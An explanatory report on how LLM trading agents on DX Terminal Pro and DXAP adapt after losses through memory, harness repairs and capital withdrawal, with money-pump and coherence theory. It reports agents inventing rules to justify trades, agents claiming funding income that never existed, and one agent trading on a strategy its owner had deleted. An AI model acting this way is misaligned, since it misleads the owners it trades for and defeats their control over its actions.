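# How AI trading agents adapt after losing money on-chain: memory, software repairs and the withdrawal of capital

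## Three ways an AI trading agent can change after a loss

An AI trading agent is a program in which a language model chooses trades and software carries them out, with real or simulated money. Many such agents trade cryptocurrency on-chain, which means a public blockchain records and settles each trade, and normally nobody can undo a completed transfer. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* that by mid-2026 such agents routinely held real money in public markets. Most of the agents in the two deployments they measured lost money.

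A loss can change an AI trading agent in three ways. The agent may write down what happened and read the note before its next decision, its developers may repair the software around the model, or its investors may withdraw their money. All three are adaptation in the everyday sense, but they change different things. A nearly two-decade-old argument in AI theory holds that competition pushes AI systems towards coherent preferences, meaning preferences that no trading partner can exploit for a sure gain. That push is supposed to come from losses, so it matters which of these things a loss changes.

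### From instruction to settlement

DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in February and March 2026, is a convenient example of how an agent reaches a trade because its operators logged every step. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Each user put ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, into a vault, an on-chain account with its own rules. An agent then traded that ether for memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on attention. The user could steer the agent but could not pick individual trades.

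The path starts with the owner's instructions. In DX Terminal Pro, owners set five sliders from 1 to 5 for trading activity, appetite for risky assets, trade size, holding style and diversification. They also gave strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry.

The harness is all the software around the model in one deployment: the prompt, tools, limits, checks and order handling. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a standard definition of a harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. Under that definition, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Many developers start from a shared framework such as ElizaOS, so the same fault can exist in many agents at once.

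Before every call to the model, the DX Terminal Pro harness fetched the owner's current settings from the blockchain and combined them in a prompt with market data, the vault's contents and the agent's recent actions. Constraints on valid actions took precedence in the prompt, followed by high-priority strategies, medium-priority strategies, slider guidance and low-priority suggestions.

An agent's memory is text that it stores about past events and reads again before later decisions. Adding a note to memory doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The note has an effect only if it is included in the prompt and changes the model's output.

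The model then produces its answer. Every agent in DX Terminal Pro called the same model, Qwen3-235B, twelve to fifteen times an hour, and each call had to produce exactly one action: buy, sell or observe.

A buy or sell is only a proposal until the harness turns it into an order. The harness rejects orders that name an invalid token, exceed the balance or a position limit, or allow too much slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price paid). Orders that pass these checks go to the blockchain for settlement, and in DX Terminal Pro 99.9% of them settled successfully. The agent's side of the system could submit swaps but could not withdraw funds or edit the owner's settings. A settled trade can't be undone, so any adaptation can only help with later trades.

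### Where the changes land

Memory is the only one of the three changes that the agent makes itself. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how trading agents use memory, and distinguishes storing earlier evidence and outcomes from reflection, in which a model reviews past trades and draws lessons from them. The paper also identifies noise in returns as a weakness, because it can hide which decision caused a loss. For example, if an agent bought too much on a rumour an hour before the whole market fell, the loss alone doesn't show how much the rumour, the position size and the timing each contributed.

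A patch is a change that developers make to a harness or a framework. It can change what goes into the model, for example by rewording the prompt or providing different tools, or constrain what comes out, for example by adding a limit on order size. It usually reaches every agent that runs the software, including agents that never lost money.

Capital can be withdrawn from an agent that has done badly, either by its owners or investors or under a fixed rule. This shrinks or stops the agent's orders but leaves its instructions, harness, memory and model unchanged. Owners in DX Terminal Pro could withdraw any ether not held in tokens, pause the agent, or liquidate its holdings. According to Barton and colleagues' later paper, they deposited 4,984 ETH in total and withdrew 4,589 ETH, or 92%. That total is weak evidence that owners withdrew because of losses, since the event had a fixed end and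 the figure includes owners who were collecting what was left.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the parts of an agent that can change into the model, the context (instructions and memory), the tools and the architecture. It leaves out capital, which is reasonable because money is not part of the program. In a market, though, the amount of money an agent controls determines how much its faults cost and how much its choices move prices.

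An owner who has lost money may rewrite the agent's instructions, which is one of two other changes that are easy to mistake for these. Because the agent's behaviour shifts after a loss, it looks from outside as if the agent has learned, when in fact the owner has. Such a rewrite needs to be reported separately, since it may alter what the agent is for as well as how well it trades. How far it takes effect also depends on the harness. Sliders limit strategy text in DX Terminal Pro, but strategy text routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider in DXAP, the same laboratory's later platform. Agents on DXAP trade perpetual futures (contracts with no expiry date), mostly with simulated money. An agent's memory can also keep a rewrite from taking effect. Barton and colleagues found that one DXAP agent ran 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that no longer existed in its settings, and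 cited that text three weeks later.

Besides patching the software around the model, developers may replace the model or train it further, and the effects of these changes can differ considerably in size. Barton and colleagues measured the effects of a newer model and a better harness separately, in a test of whether the laboratory's own systems could construct a successful swap on an Ethereum exchange. Anthropic's Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96% of the time in March 2026. Harness improvements like those in DX Terminal Pro then raised the rate to 99.9%. Failures per thousand attempts therefore fell from 130 to 40 with the newer model, and then to 1 with the harness improvements. The test does not measure profit, since a well-formed order can still be a bad trade. The laboratory also fine-tuned a model on 41,203 turns from its own harness, which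 improved its score on an internal test of trading decisions from 119 to 96, where lower is better.

| Part of the agent | Who changes it after a loss | How the change counts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instructions | The owner | Separately |
| Harness, including order checks | The developer | Patch |
| Memory | The agent | Memory |
| Model | The developer | Developer's change, with patches |
| Money behind the orders | Owners, investors or a rule | Capital withdrawal |

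### Which losses are evidence of incoherence

Coherence means having preferences and beliefs that fit together as those of an expected-utility maximizer do. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights that number by how likely it takes the outcome to be, and picks the act with the highest total:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Here $Cr(s)$ is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state $s$, and $U(s_a)$ is the utility of what happens in that state if the agent does $a$. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The bet is worth £3 on average. A coherent agent whose utility increases linearly with its money takes the bet, and half the time it ends up £4 poorer even though nothing is wrong with it.

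A market loss is money lost because prices moved against a position or fees exceeded gains. Many such losses happen because a risky bet turned out badly or the trader had worse information than others. Barton and colleagues put the DXAP fleet's realized loss from 8 June to 26 July 2026 at $217,000 with fees at a uniform rate and $148,000 without fees, so fees account for about a third of the loss and the trades for the rest. An agent with inaccurate beliefs about prices can keep losing money this way indefinitely and still be coherent, because coherence depends on whether its beliefs and preferences fit together, not on whether its beliefs are accurate.

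An exploitation loss is money lost because another party took advantage of a predictable fault in the agent or its software. Even these losses are mostly poor evidence that an agent's preferences are incoherent. Bales calls an agent "exploitable" only if the structure of its preferences would lead it through a series of choices to a guaranteed loss, and observes that people usually take advantage of one another in other ways, such as giving false information, trading against less-informed investors or making threats from a stronger position. Coherent preferences don't protect an agent against any of these. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds the same restriction into the test by requiring that the exploiter use no knowledge the agent lacks. So when an attacker tricks an agent into sending its tokens to the wrong address, the agent suffers an exploitation loss, but the theft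 is no evidence that its preferences were incoherent.

Accidents can also expose positions to larger losses, without an adversary or anyone's preferences being involved. In one 48-hour window on DXAP, 24 of 35 newly opened positions went without the protective orders that should have closed them at a set loss or gain, because of a quota error that the software could not retry.

An account balance combines all of these. Identifying incoherence requires the sequence of trades and a reason to think the agent's preferences stayed the same throughout. An agent that sells a token and buys it back an hour later may have received news in between.

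### The argument from competition

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from the year before, put the argument in terms of adversaries. They have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and so the other agents in an economy act as a force towards rational behaviour. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, and Bales both set out versions with explicit premises, in each case in order to attack them. For a market the argument runs like this:

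1. An agent that does not choose as an expected-utility maximizer would accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Other traders can profit by finding such a series and offering it, so in a competitive market somebody will.
3. The agent accepts the trades and loses money.
4. The loss leads to a change that removes the fault.
5. As this repeats, exploitable preferences disappear from the agents that still trade, until those agents choose as expected-utility maximizers do.

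Step 1 relies on representation theorems, which show that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Bales uses four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Continuity applies when an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. The agent must prefer some gamble between X and Z to a certain Y if the chance of X is high enough, and prefer the certain Y if that chance is low enough. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y keep that preference when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third prospect. To support step 1, one needs a ruinous series of trades for each axiom that an agent might break.

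Omohundro noted that economic competition can only push agents to fix faults that competitors are currently exploiting. He expected self-improving AI to go further, by examining its own structure for every possible vulnerability and removing those that would not take too many resources to remove.

### A money pump

The standard example of step 1 is an agent with circular preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a customer who pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then freely swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it where it started but with less money.

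With a percentage fee the circle becomes expensive. Take an agent that prefers token B to token A, C to B, and A to C, in the plain sense that it would choose that way whenever someone offered it the pair. Let the three tokens have equal and constant prices, and let the agent pay 1% of what it holds for each swap. It starts with 100 units of A. The first swap leaves it with 99 units of B, the second with 98.01 units of C, and the third with 97.03 units of A. After $n$ loops it holds

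$$100\times 0.99^{3n}$$

units, which is about 74 after ten loops and less than 50 after 23. At no point did it accept a swap that it did not want.

The money pump works without an adversary. Every swap in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3% in fees, and at that rate an agent with circular preferences would lose about half its money to the venue in ten loops. This would look like an ordinary market loss in the accounts.

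An agent that could foresee all three offers would do better. It would see that accepting C leads to A minus the fees, which it likes less than B, so it would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson shows that a different sequence exploits this agent too. The exploiter first asks for a small fee to let the agent keep A, and tells it that if it refuses, it will be offered C, and then B if it turns down C. The agent foresees that refusing would leave it with C. It prefers A minus the fee to C, so it pays the fee to keep A.

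Today's trading agents may not require the cleverer version. Gustafsson uses "myopic choice" to mean assessing each offer as if it were the only one. A harness encourages this when it requests a single action from a model every four or five minutes, with only the recent actions and notes in the prompt to connect one decision to the next.

Where the adaptation happens matters at step 4. Bales lists three possible sources of pressure at that step: human developers' efforts, selection (including money flowing to the more capable systems), and AI that improves AI. The first two correspond to patches and capital withdrawal. Memory is a looser match for the third, since Bales has in mind AI that generates training data or discovers better training methods, which would change a system much more than a trading agent's notes do.

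Suppose the agent in the example has gone round the circle ten times and has 74 units left. It might store a note that the circle cost it 26 units, and the model might then decline further swaps as long as the note stays in the file and reaches the prompt. A developer might add a rule that blocks any purchase of a token the agent sold within the past day. The order check would then stop the loop, but the model would keep proposing the same swaps. Or the owner might withdraw the 74 units. The losses would stop because the agent had nothing left to trade with, but the next owner to fund it would lose money in the same way.

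## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents whose software was frozen

DX Research Group (DXRG), the laboratory behind DX Terminal Pro, repaired many faults during testing, then left the model and the harness unchanged throughout the event, which ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Any change in the agents' behaviour during those three weeks should therefore have a cause other than software repairs, which helps to separate the three kinds of change.

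Most of the evidence comes from two papers by Barton and colleagues, who built the system. Outsiders can check the trades on the blockchain, but the figures on how the agents reasoned come from the laboratory itself.

### A closed market with twelve tokens

Owners funded 3,505 vaults, at most one per wallet, and 3,454 of them were active. The agents traded 12 memecoins on Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Only agents could trade these tokens during the event, so prices depended on their trades.

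Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, with 2.0% going to the protocol and 0.3% to those who funded the trading pool. An agent that bought a token and later sold it therefore needed the price to rise by about 4.8% to break even. Over the event, the harness called the model 7.5 million times, which led to roughly 300,000 on-chain actions and about $20 million in trading volume.

DXRG (2026) announced in a press release that the market would also remove the token with the lowest market value at set intervals from the seventh day, until only one remained on day 21. The protocol used the money in the removed token's pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the removed token received compensation in proportion to their holdings, so a token could still be worth holding even if its price crashed before its removal.

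### Repairs before launch

The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It already had experience from a simulation with play money in May 2025. In *DX Research Group on the Agent Arena*, a co-founder told Bauman (2026) that 15% of attempts to execute a good trade in that simulation failed.

For the new event, the team ran test markets with typically about 2,000 agents. Between these runs, it replayed 3,000 saved situations to compare prompts on the same market data, holdings and settings. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by what had driven each decision. When a fault showed up, the team traced it to a particular feature of the prompt or software, made a small change and measured again on the same situations.

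One of the worst faults was that agents invented rules. In 57% of decisions to sell, they cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt included an agent's earlier decisions, so an invented rule could later look like a precedent and lead to more trades, each with its own fee. The team removed wording that sounded like law, added a statement that earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share of sell decisions that cited an invented rule then fell to 3%.

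Other agents traded too little. They noticed price moves but declined to trade because the 2.3% fee came before the description of the market in the prompt. Barton and colleagues found that when the sentence about fees was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of reasoning samples mentioned fees. When they moved it to the first paragraph, 74% did. Fees were the leading reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10% after the team put the fee next to the typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

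Reading order also weakened owners' high-priority strategies. These were supposed to override the general guidance on how often to trade, but because they came after it in the prompt, the guidance still blocked action in 68.6% of observations. The team fixed this by putting the exceptions first.

The largest improvement in testing came from explaining the removal rule properly. When the DOGPANTS token crashed before its removal, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holders were due compensation. The prompt had described the crash first, and the agents took the crash as a sign that their reasons for buying had failed. The team added the removal mechanics from the event's whitepaper to the prompt, starting with the payout, and let each agent decide what to do. In the affected test population, the share of capital that agents put into tokens later rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

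For a while, agents at level 5, the most active setting on the activity slider, traded on only 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. The team had given agents at each level a minimum percentage of the time to observe, intending it as loose guidance, but the agents treated these numbers as targets. Replacing the percentages with comparative wording corrected the order. Some agents also misread a limit on position size, taking "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal weights and rebalancing towards them at every call.

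Finally, some agents treated the time since their last trade as a signal, reasoning, for example, "last trade was 6 ticks ago", where a tick is one call to the model. The team banned trading on a fixed rhythm and filtered repeated observations out of the agents' memory. Barton and colleagues say such reasoning became less common in their samples, but they give no rate.

These tests are the strongest causal evidence from DX Terminal Pro, since the team could run different prompts on the same situations. They differ from the process in the argument from competition, where a loss leads to the repair, because the developers found faults by reading the agents' reasoning and checking behaviour against settings before any owner's money was at risk. Some of these faults might never have shown up as losses, because an agent that gives fees too much weight keeps its ether.

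It's also unclear how much the repairs helped owners financially. The team measured whether agents followed their settings and understood the market's rules, and it treated an increase in capital held in tokens as progress. But an agent that never traded would have kept all of its ether, and most agents finished the event with less.

The final prompt told agents to wait about 40 minutes before rebuying a token they had sold, and to avoid a round trip in the same token unless something new had happened. This resembles the rule against circular trading that a developer might use to stop a money pump. Urgent instructions from the owner could override the wait. Barton and colleagues do not report how many round trips the instruction prevented.

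### What changed during the freeze

According to Barton and colleagues, the model version, sampling settings, prompt template and order checks stayed the same for all 21 days. But the template they print comes from the final day and says that the tournament is in its final stage, which would have been false on the first day. The software may have inserted this line automatically, as it did with other passages that depended on the situation, or someone may have edited it. The line is about removing tokens, so it probably has little to do with the changes in reasoning.

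If there were no patches, a change during the event could come from the agents' memory, their owners' instructions, market conditions or the mix of agents that were trading. In their later paper, Barton and colleagues report that fabrication fell from 13.3% to 6.1% of trades over the three weeks. Any of these factors could have contributed to the fall, so it does not by itself show that the agents learned from experience.

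The design of the agents' memory makes this unlikely. Barton and colleagues deliberately kept memory short, structured and labelled by source. The prompt listed an agent's recent actions, with times and details, separately from the owner's current strategies, and told the agent that only the current strategies were binding. The team had considered open-ended memory and retrieving older text by similarity of meaning, but found that old text often increased the risk of hallucination because the market, settings and strategies had changed since the agent wrote it. The team observed this while building the system and did not test it in the main evaluation.

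An agent with this kind of memory had little chance to build up lessons over three weeks. It could see the purchase price and current gain or loss of each token it still held, but a trade it closed in the first week would have dropped off the list of recent actions long before the third. Memory could also make fabrication worse, since an invented reason in one entry might influence the next decision.

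A change in the mix of agents could produce the same fall without any learning. Suppose half of all trades come from agents that fabricate reasons 20% of the time, and the other half from agents that do so 6% of the time. The overall rate is 13%, but it drops to 6% if the first group stops trading, even though no agent has changed. The population did shift during the event. DXRG (2026) reported just over 1,500 owners in a press release on 27 February, so many of the eventual 3,505 vaults seem to have joined later.

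Owners may also have written clearer instructions over time, which would have given agents real thresholds to cite. As tokens disappeared, the agents had fewer options and faced different decisions from those of the first week. A better test would follow only the vaults that traded throughout and whose owners never changed their instructions. If fabrication fell as much in those vaults, changes in instructions or in the mix of agents could not explain the decline. Neither paper reports this comparison.

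Fabrication also persisted in 41% to 54% of observations, the calls that ended without an on-chain action. These made up about 96% of all calls, so the fabrication affected a large share of the agents' decisions. If the agents had learned in general not to invent reasons, the rate should have fallen here too. An invented reason to do nothing incurs no fee, but it can keep an agent in a token that is losing value.

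None of these figures can be compared directly with the 3% from testing. The 3% is the rate of invented rules in decisions to sell, among test agents with partly synthetic settings, while the 13.3% covers fabrication in all trades, including purchases, among agents with real owners. If sales made up half of all trades and still had a 3% rate, purchases would need a rate of about 24% to give the overall figure. That is possible, so the higher number doesn't prove that the repair stopped working after launch. But the 3% is a poor guide to how often the live agents made things up.

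### Agents that moved together

The agents partly created the market conditions they traded in. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases a minute. The agents could not talk to each other, but they all read the same market data, and every purchase added to the volume and upward momentum that other agents saw at their next call.

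Selling worked in a similar way. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades during the event, in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest wave had 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. They don't isolate a cause. Human traders chase popular assets too, but these agents all had the same model and prompt template, which probably made the effect stronger.

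In 92.9% of trades, however, other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction within the same five-minute window. Different settings, strategies and existing holdings were enough to make the same model buy in one vault and sell in another.

Portfolios became more alike over time. Barton and colleagues measured the overlap between two portfolios by dividing the number of tokens found in both by the number found in either. The average rose from 0.304 to 0.473. The removal of tokens would have increased the overlap anyway, since there were fewer left to hold, so the rise does not by itself show that agents drew the same lessons from their losses.

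Agents that followed the crowd often lost money. Of the 908 launch-day buyers of FEET, 82 still held it when the team measured their results, and 89% of those were at a loss. Their average return was −20.1%. These are market losses. A trader who could predict the crowd might have bought just before it and sold to it, which would make these exploitation losses, but neither paper documents this.

### Returns and owners' instructions

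The median vault returned 0.492 times its owner's stake, a loss of about half, and only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit.

Fees explain some of the median loss. At 2.3%, trading volume of $20 million produces about $460,000 in fees, less than a tenth of the $6.1 million that DXRG said owners had deposited by 27 February. Small vaults that traded often may have paid a much larger share of their money in fees, but fees alone are unlikely to account for the median loss, and the rest would have to come from the trades.

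Barton and colleagues found that owners who gave concrete instructions, specifying exit conditions or parameter changes, were profitable 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. The later paper gives the same ratio but compares these owners with "the median", so the comparison group is uncertain. Among 87 owners who never used the chat, only the sliders and the strategy page, 41% made a profit.

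Because this was not an experiment, the owners who wrote precise instructions may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about trading, watching the market more closely or withdrawing at better times. The group of 87 is also small. The result is consistent with clear instructions helping, but it does not show how much an owner with vague instructions would have gained by rewriting the strategy.

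Instructions seem to have affected what the agents did. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of calls, and those at the highest on 16.8%. With the trade-size slider at level 1, agents spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase, compared with about 95% at level 5. Strategy text could partly offset a slider. At the lowest activity setting, agents with insistent text traded on 3.95% of calls, compared with 1.51% for the others.

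An owner who had just lost money could therefore change an agent's behaviour substantially within minutes. The 4.2-fold difference does not show how often owners did this, because it compares different owners rather than the same owner before and after a loss.

### Did money leave the worst agents?

In the press release of 27 February, DXRG's founder, Timothy Barton, called the event "financial Darwinism". However, the rules removed only weak tokens. An agent that traded badly kept its remaining money unless its owner withdrew it.

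Owners withdrew 92% of the deposited ether, but this doesn't show whether they were responding to bad trading, because they had reason to collect whatever was left when the event ended.

The figure is also much higher than one might expect, given that the median vault lost about half its stake. Larger vaults may have done better than smaller ones, or owners may have deposited ether that their agents never used. Some owners may have withdrawn and deposited the same ether more than once, which would raise both totals. The aggregate figures don't show which of these happened.

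The data needed to compare withdrawals with performance should exist. Barton and colleagues point to a public dashboard on Dune, a service for querying blockchain records. A guide to the project's programming interface, skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, lists one query for each vault's deposits and withdrawals and another for its history of profit and loss, and someone could match the results. Neither paper does this or reports withdrawals by performance.

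A useful analysis would rank vaults by their return up to a given day and check whether owners withdrew a larger share of capital from the worst ones over the next few days. It would have to leave out the end of the event. It would also have to account for ether that agents had already put into tokens, which owners could not withdraw directly. Otherwise, an owner stuck in a losing position would look like one who had chosen to stay.

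Every vault used the same model and harness, so even a clear pattern in how money moved between vaults could reflect better instructions, luckier positions or both, but not a better model.

Rewards may also have distorted the owners' decisions. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026), an article the crypto exchange reposted, describes a post-event token distribution based 80% on trading volume, 10% on time active and 10% on retention, with bonuses for keeping strategies active through the last day. The article gives the number of tokens as sixteen, which was the plan before launch, so it is not fully reliable. If its account of the rewards is right, some owners had a reason to leave money with a losing agent and let it keep trading.

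## DXAP: agents that kept notes while they traded

The agents in DX Terminal Pro could see only a short list of their recent actions. On DXRG's next platform, DXAP, agents kept a file of notes that they could add to and rewrite. Barton and colleagues measured DXAP from 8 June to 15 August 2026. Users had created 500 to 599 agents by then, depending on which ones the team counted. Between 91 and 117 were active at a time, and nearly all of these ran on the same model, Qwen3.7-plus.

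Each agent ran on a schedule, ranging from every 15 minutes to every four hours, or when a trigger it had set went off. On each turn, it could use ten tools to look at the market, edit its notes and place orders. The agents took 231,638 turns, which produced 14,596 fills (completed orders).

Most agents started with $10,000 of simulated money. Six of the 19 users also traded with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000, for a total of 5,035 fills. Barton and colleagues analyse the simulated and real accounts together, so the results below mostly describe simulated trading.

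### Perpetual futures and what the simulation left out

A perpetual future follows the price of an asset. A trader takes a long position if they expect the price to rise and a short position if they expect it to fall. The trader puts up only part of the position's value as collateral, or margin. Leverage is the position's value divided by the margin. At 5× leverage, $1,000 of margin supports a $5,000 position, and a 1% fall in the price costs the holder of a long position 5% of the margin. If losses use up most of the margin, the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position.

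DXAP used live prices from Hyperliquid, the largest decentralized exchange for these contracts, but it simulated the orders and filled each one at the current reference price. It therefore left out the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, found that average spreads for Hyperliquid's ten most active contracts in July 2026 ranged from 0.20 basis points for Bitcoin to 7.13 for a token called PUMP. Buying and later selling at market prices costs about one spread in total, on top of fees, which the team standardized at 11 basis points for the two trades. The missing cost is trivial for Bitcoin but substantial for PUMP, and DXAP agents could trade about 100 contracts, most of them less active than these ten.

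The simulation also left out funding, an hourly payment between long and short traders that keeps the contract's price close to the asset's. According to Hyperliquid's *Funding* documentation page, long traders pay 0.00125% of the position's value per hour when the two prices are close. In one four-day sample, DXAP agents held their positions for a median of about two hours, so funding on a typical long position would have been only a quarter of a basis point. But the rate can reach 4% an hour when many traders crowd onto one side.

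Finally, the simulation liquidated positions too late. For a long position that has its own separate margin, the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* give a liquidation price of

$$P_{liq}=P_0\,\frac{1-1/L}{1-m}$$

where $P_0$ is the entry price, $L$ is the leverage and $m$ is the maintenance margin, the smallest share of the position's value that the collateral must cover. DXAP set $m$ at 0.4% for every contract, so it would liquidate a 5× position opened at $100 when the price reached $80.32. On the real exchange, $m$ is 1.25% for contracts that allow 40× leverage and 10% for those that allow only 5×, which gives $81.01 and $88.89. Barton and colleagues estimate that the simulation liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the exchange would. At 5× leverage, the difference is that large only on the contracts with the strictest limits.

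### What agents did with their notes

The agents performed 77,269 memory operations, about one for every three turns. Two-thirds were compactions, in which the model rewrites its notes to make them shorter. In 40% of compactions, about 20,000 in all, the file got longer instead. The agent may have added something useful during the rewrite, but a longer file can also let old material pile up in the prompt.

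One agent opened nearly all its positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, probably because it had copied the strategy into its notes, where the deletion had no effect. Barton and colleagues call such leftovers "ghost strategies" but do not report how many agents had them.

Some agents also reported income from funding payments, which the simulation never made. An agent that stores such a claim bases later decisions on a false account of its results. DXRG reconstructs results from the fills instead of relying on agents' reports of profit.

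Across the fleet, agents that wrote to memory more often tended to have worse results. The correlation was −0.200 (p = 0.002), so chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong. The link is still weak, since how often agents wrote is associated with only about 4% of the variation in results (the correlation squared).

It also doesn't show that writing notes caused losses. Losing agents may write more because a loss gives them something to explain. The schedule could also produce the same pattern. An agent that wakes up every 15 minutes has 16 times as many turns as one that wakes up every four hours, so it has more chances to write notes and to pay trading fees. Comparing agents with the same schedule and a similar number of trades would help, but Barton and colleagues don't report this. Controlled studies avoid the problem by changing the memory while keeping the model the same.

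Barton and colleagues describe memory as "a contamination channel". The ghost strategy supports this better than the correlation does, because the agent cited the outdated text as its reason for trading.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate notes, because luck has a large effect on results. When the team ran identical setups on schedules that differed by 15 minutes, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. An agent that lost $88 might conclude that its strategy was bad, even though the same strategy made money on the other schedule.

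### Leverage stayed the same

Barton and colleagues found that an owner's settings affected the size of an agent's positions far more than the agent's recent profit or loss did, although one would expect an agent that learned from losses to take less risk after a bad run. Each step up on the risk slider added 0.425 to leverage. When owners named a leverage in their strategy text, agents followed it closely, with a correlation of 0.836.

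Agents didn't adjust leverage to volatility either. The team sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by price volatility in the day before entry. Median leverage was 5× in all six, although typical hourly moves ranged from 0.31% in the calmest group to 1.75% in the most volatile. At 5×, the price has to move about 20% to cause a liquidation, which is about 65 typical hourly moves in the calmest group but only 11 in the most volatile. From the calmest group to the most volatile, the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%, and the median return fell from −10.6 to −98.2 basis points.

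Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they made up 74% of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed momentum strategies (betting that recent price moves will continue) and had the trading-frequency slider at its highest setting. This group held about 11% of all positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings opened 411 positions and had no liquidations.

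DXRG tried to make agents reason about this risk with a new prompt that required them to calculate and state their liquidation distance (how far the price could move before a liquidation) before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as when they did not state it. Of the positions where they stated it, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

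These percentages do not show that the calculation made trades more dangerous. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were about to trade aggressively. But if the sizes were the same, the agents must have been aggressive in some other way, such as choosing more volatile tokens or holding them longer. The unchanged sizes are better evidence that the prompt failed, because it was meant to change them. A cleaner test would be to give the instruction to a random half of the agents and compare the two halves, keeping agents that ignored it in the comparison.

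The team also looked for signs of danger that software could detect before an agent placed an order. They gave a small language model the same text as the trading agent and used the small model's internal activity to predict liquidations. These predictions were better than a forecast from 25 simple measurements only when the text included the order itself. In that case, the riskiest 10% of orders included 71 of the 205 liquidations when ranked by the model's activity, and 57 when ranked by the simple measurements. Barton and colleagues treat this result as provisional. If it holds up, checking an order after the agent has written it would be more useful than looking for warning signs earlier in the turn.

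### A fixed stop and target

Automatically attaching two exit orders to each new position did much better than the prompt. A stop closes the position after a 2% loss, and a target closes it after a 4% gain. For a long position opened at $100, these are at $98 and $104. Barton and colleagues estimate that this would have improved the average result by 39.0 basis points per position (interval 21.3 to 56.5), or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

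The team describes the estimate as paired and day-clustered but gives few details. A paired estimate compares two results for the same position, here the actual return and the return with the stop and target. The team tested 16 exit rules, which suggests that it calculated the alternatives from recorded prices instead of testing each one live. Day-clustering accounts for the market conditions shared by positions opened on the same day. Treating every position as independent would make the intervals about 2.5 times too narrow.

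Most of the gain comes from avoiding blow-ups. The stop and target saved an average of 717 basis points on each of the 205 positions that ended in liquidation, and 16.6 on each of the other 6,195. Together these give the overall figure:

$$\frac{205\times717+6195\times16.6}{6400}\approx39.0$$

The liquidated positions contribute about 23 of the 39 basis points, even though they are only 3% of the total.

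Even with the best of the 16 exit rules, the fleet would have lost 9.5 basis points per position, with an interval of −25.1 to +8.2. This is not surprising, because an exit rule can't create an advantage if prices move at random. For example, a randomly moving price that starts at $100 reaches $98 before $104 two times out of three. A trader who exits at those prices loses $2 twice for every $4 gain and breaks even before fees. For the rule to beat the agents' own exits, prices must have tended to keep moving against the positions that agents held on to. About 78% of the fleet's entries in mid-August were long. If that was typical, the rule might help less in a rising market.

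Barton and colleagues also point to profits that the agents missed. 43.2% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day of entry, and about half of those closed at a loss. With the volatility in the team's six groups, a random walk would get 3% ahead within 24 hours about 42% of the time, so the missed profits are weak evidence that the agents picked good trades and exited them badly.

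On a real exchange, the stop could also work less well than in the estimate. According to Hyperliquid's support page *My TP/SL did not execute correctly*, a stop order can by default fill at a price up to 10% away from its trigger. But the exchange liquidates positions earlier than the simulation does, so there may be more liquidations for a stop to prevent.

Evidence from other Hyperliquid accounts also favours mechanical stops over watching for bad behaviour. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (Peng, 2026) studied 2,477 accounts that lost most of their value through trading. The trader's behaviour got worse before the account started to lose value in only 9% of them, and 69% showed no gradual change in behaviour. In the sudden cases, a simple limit on losses would have given a warning just as early.

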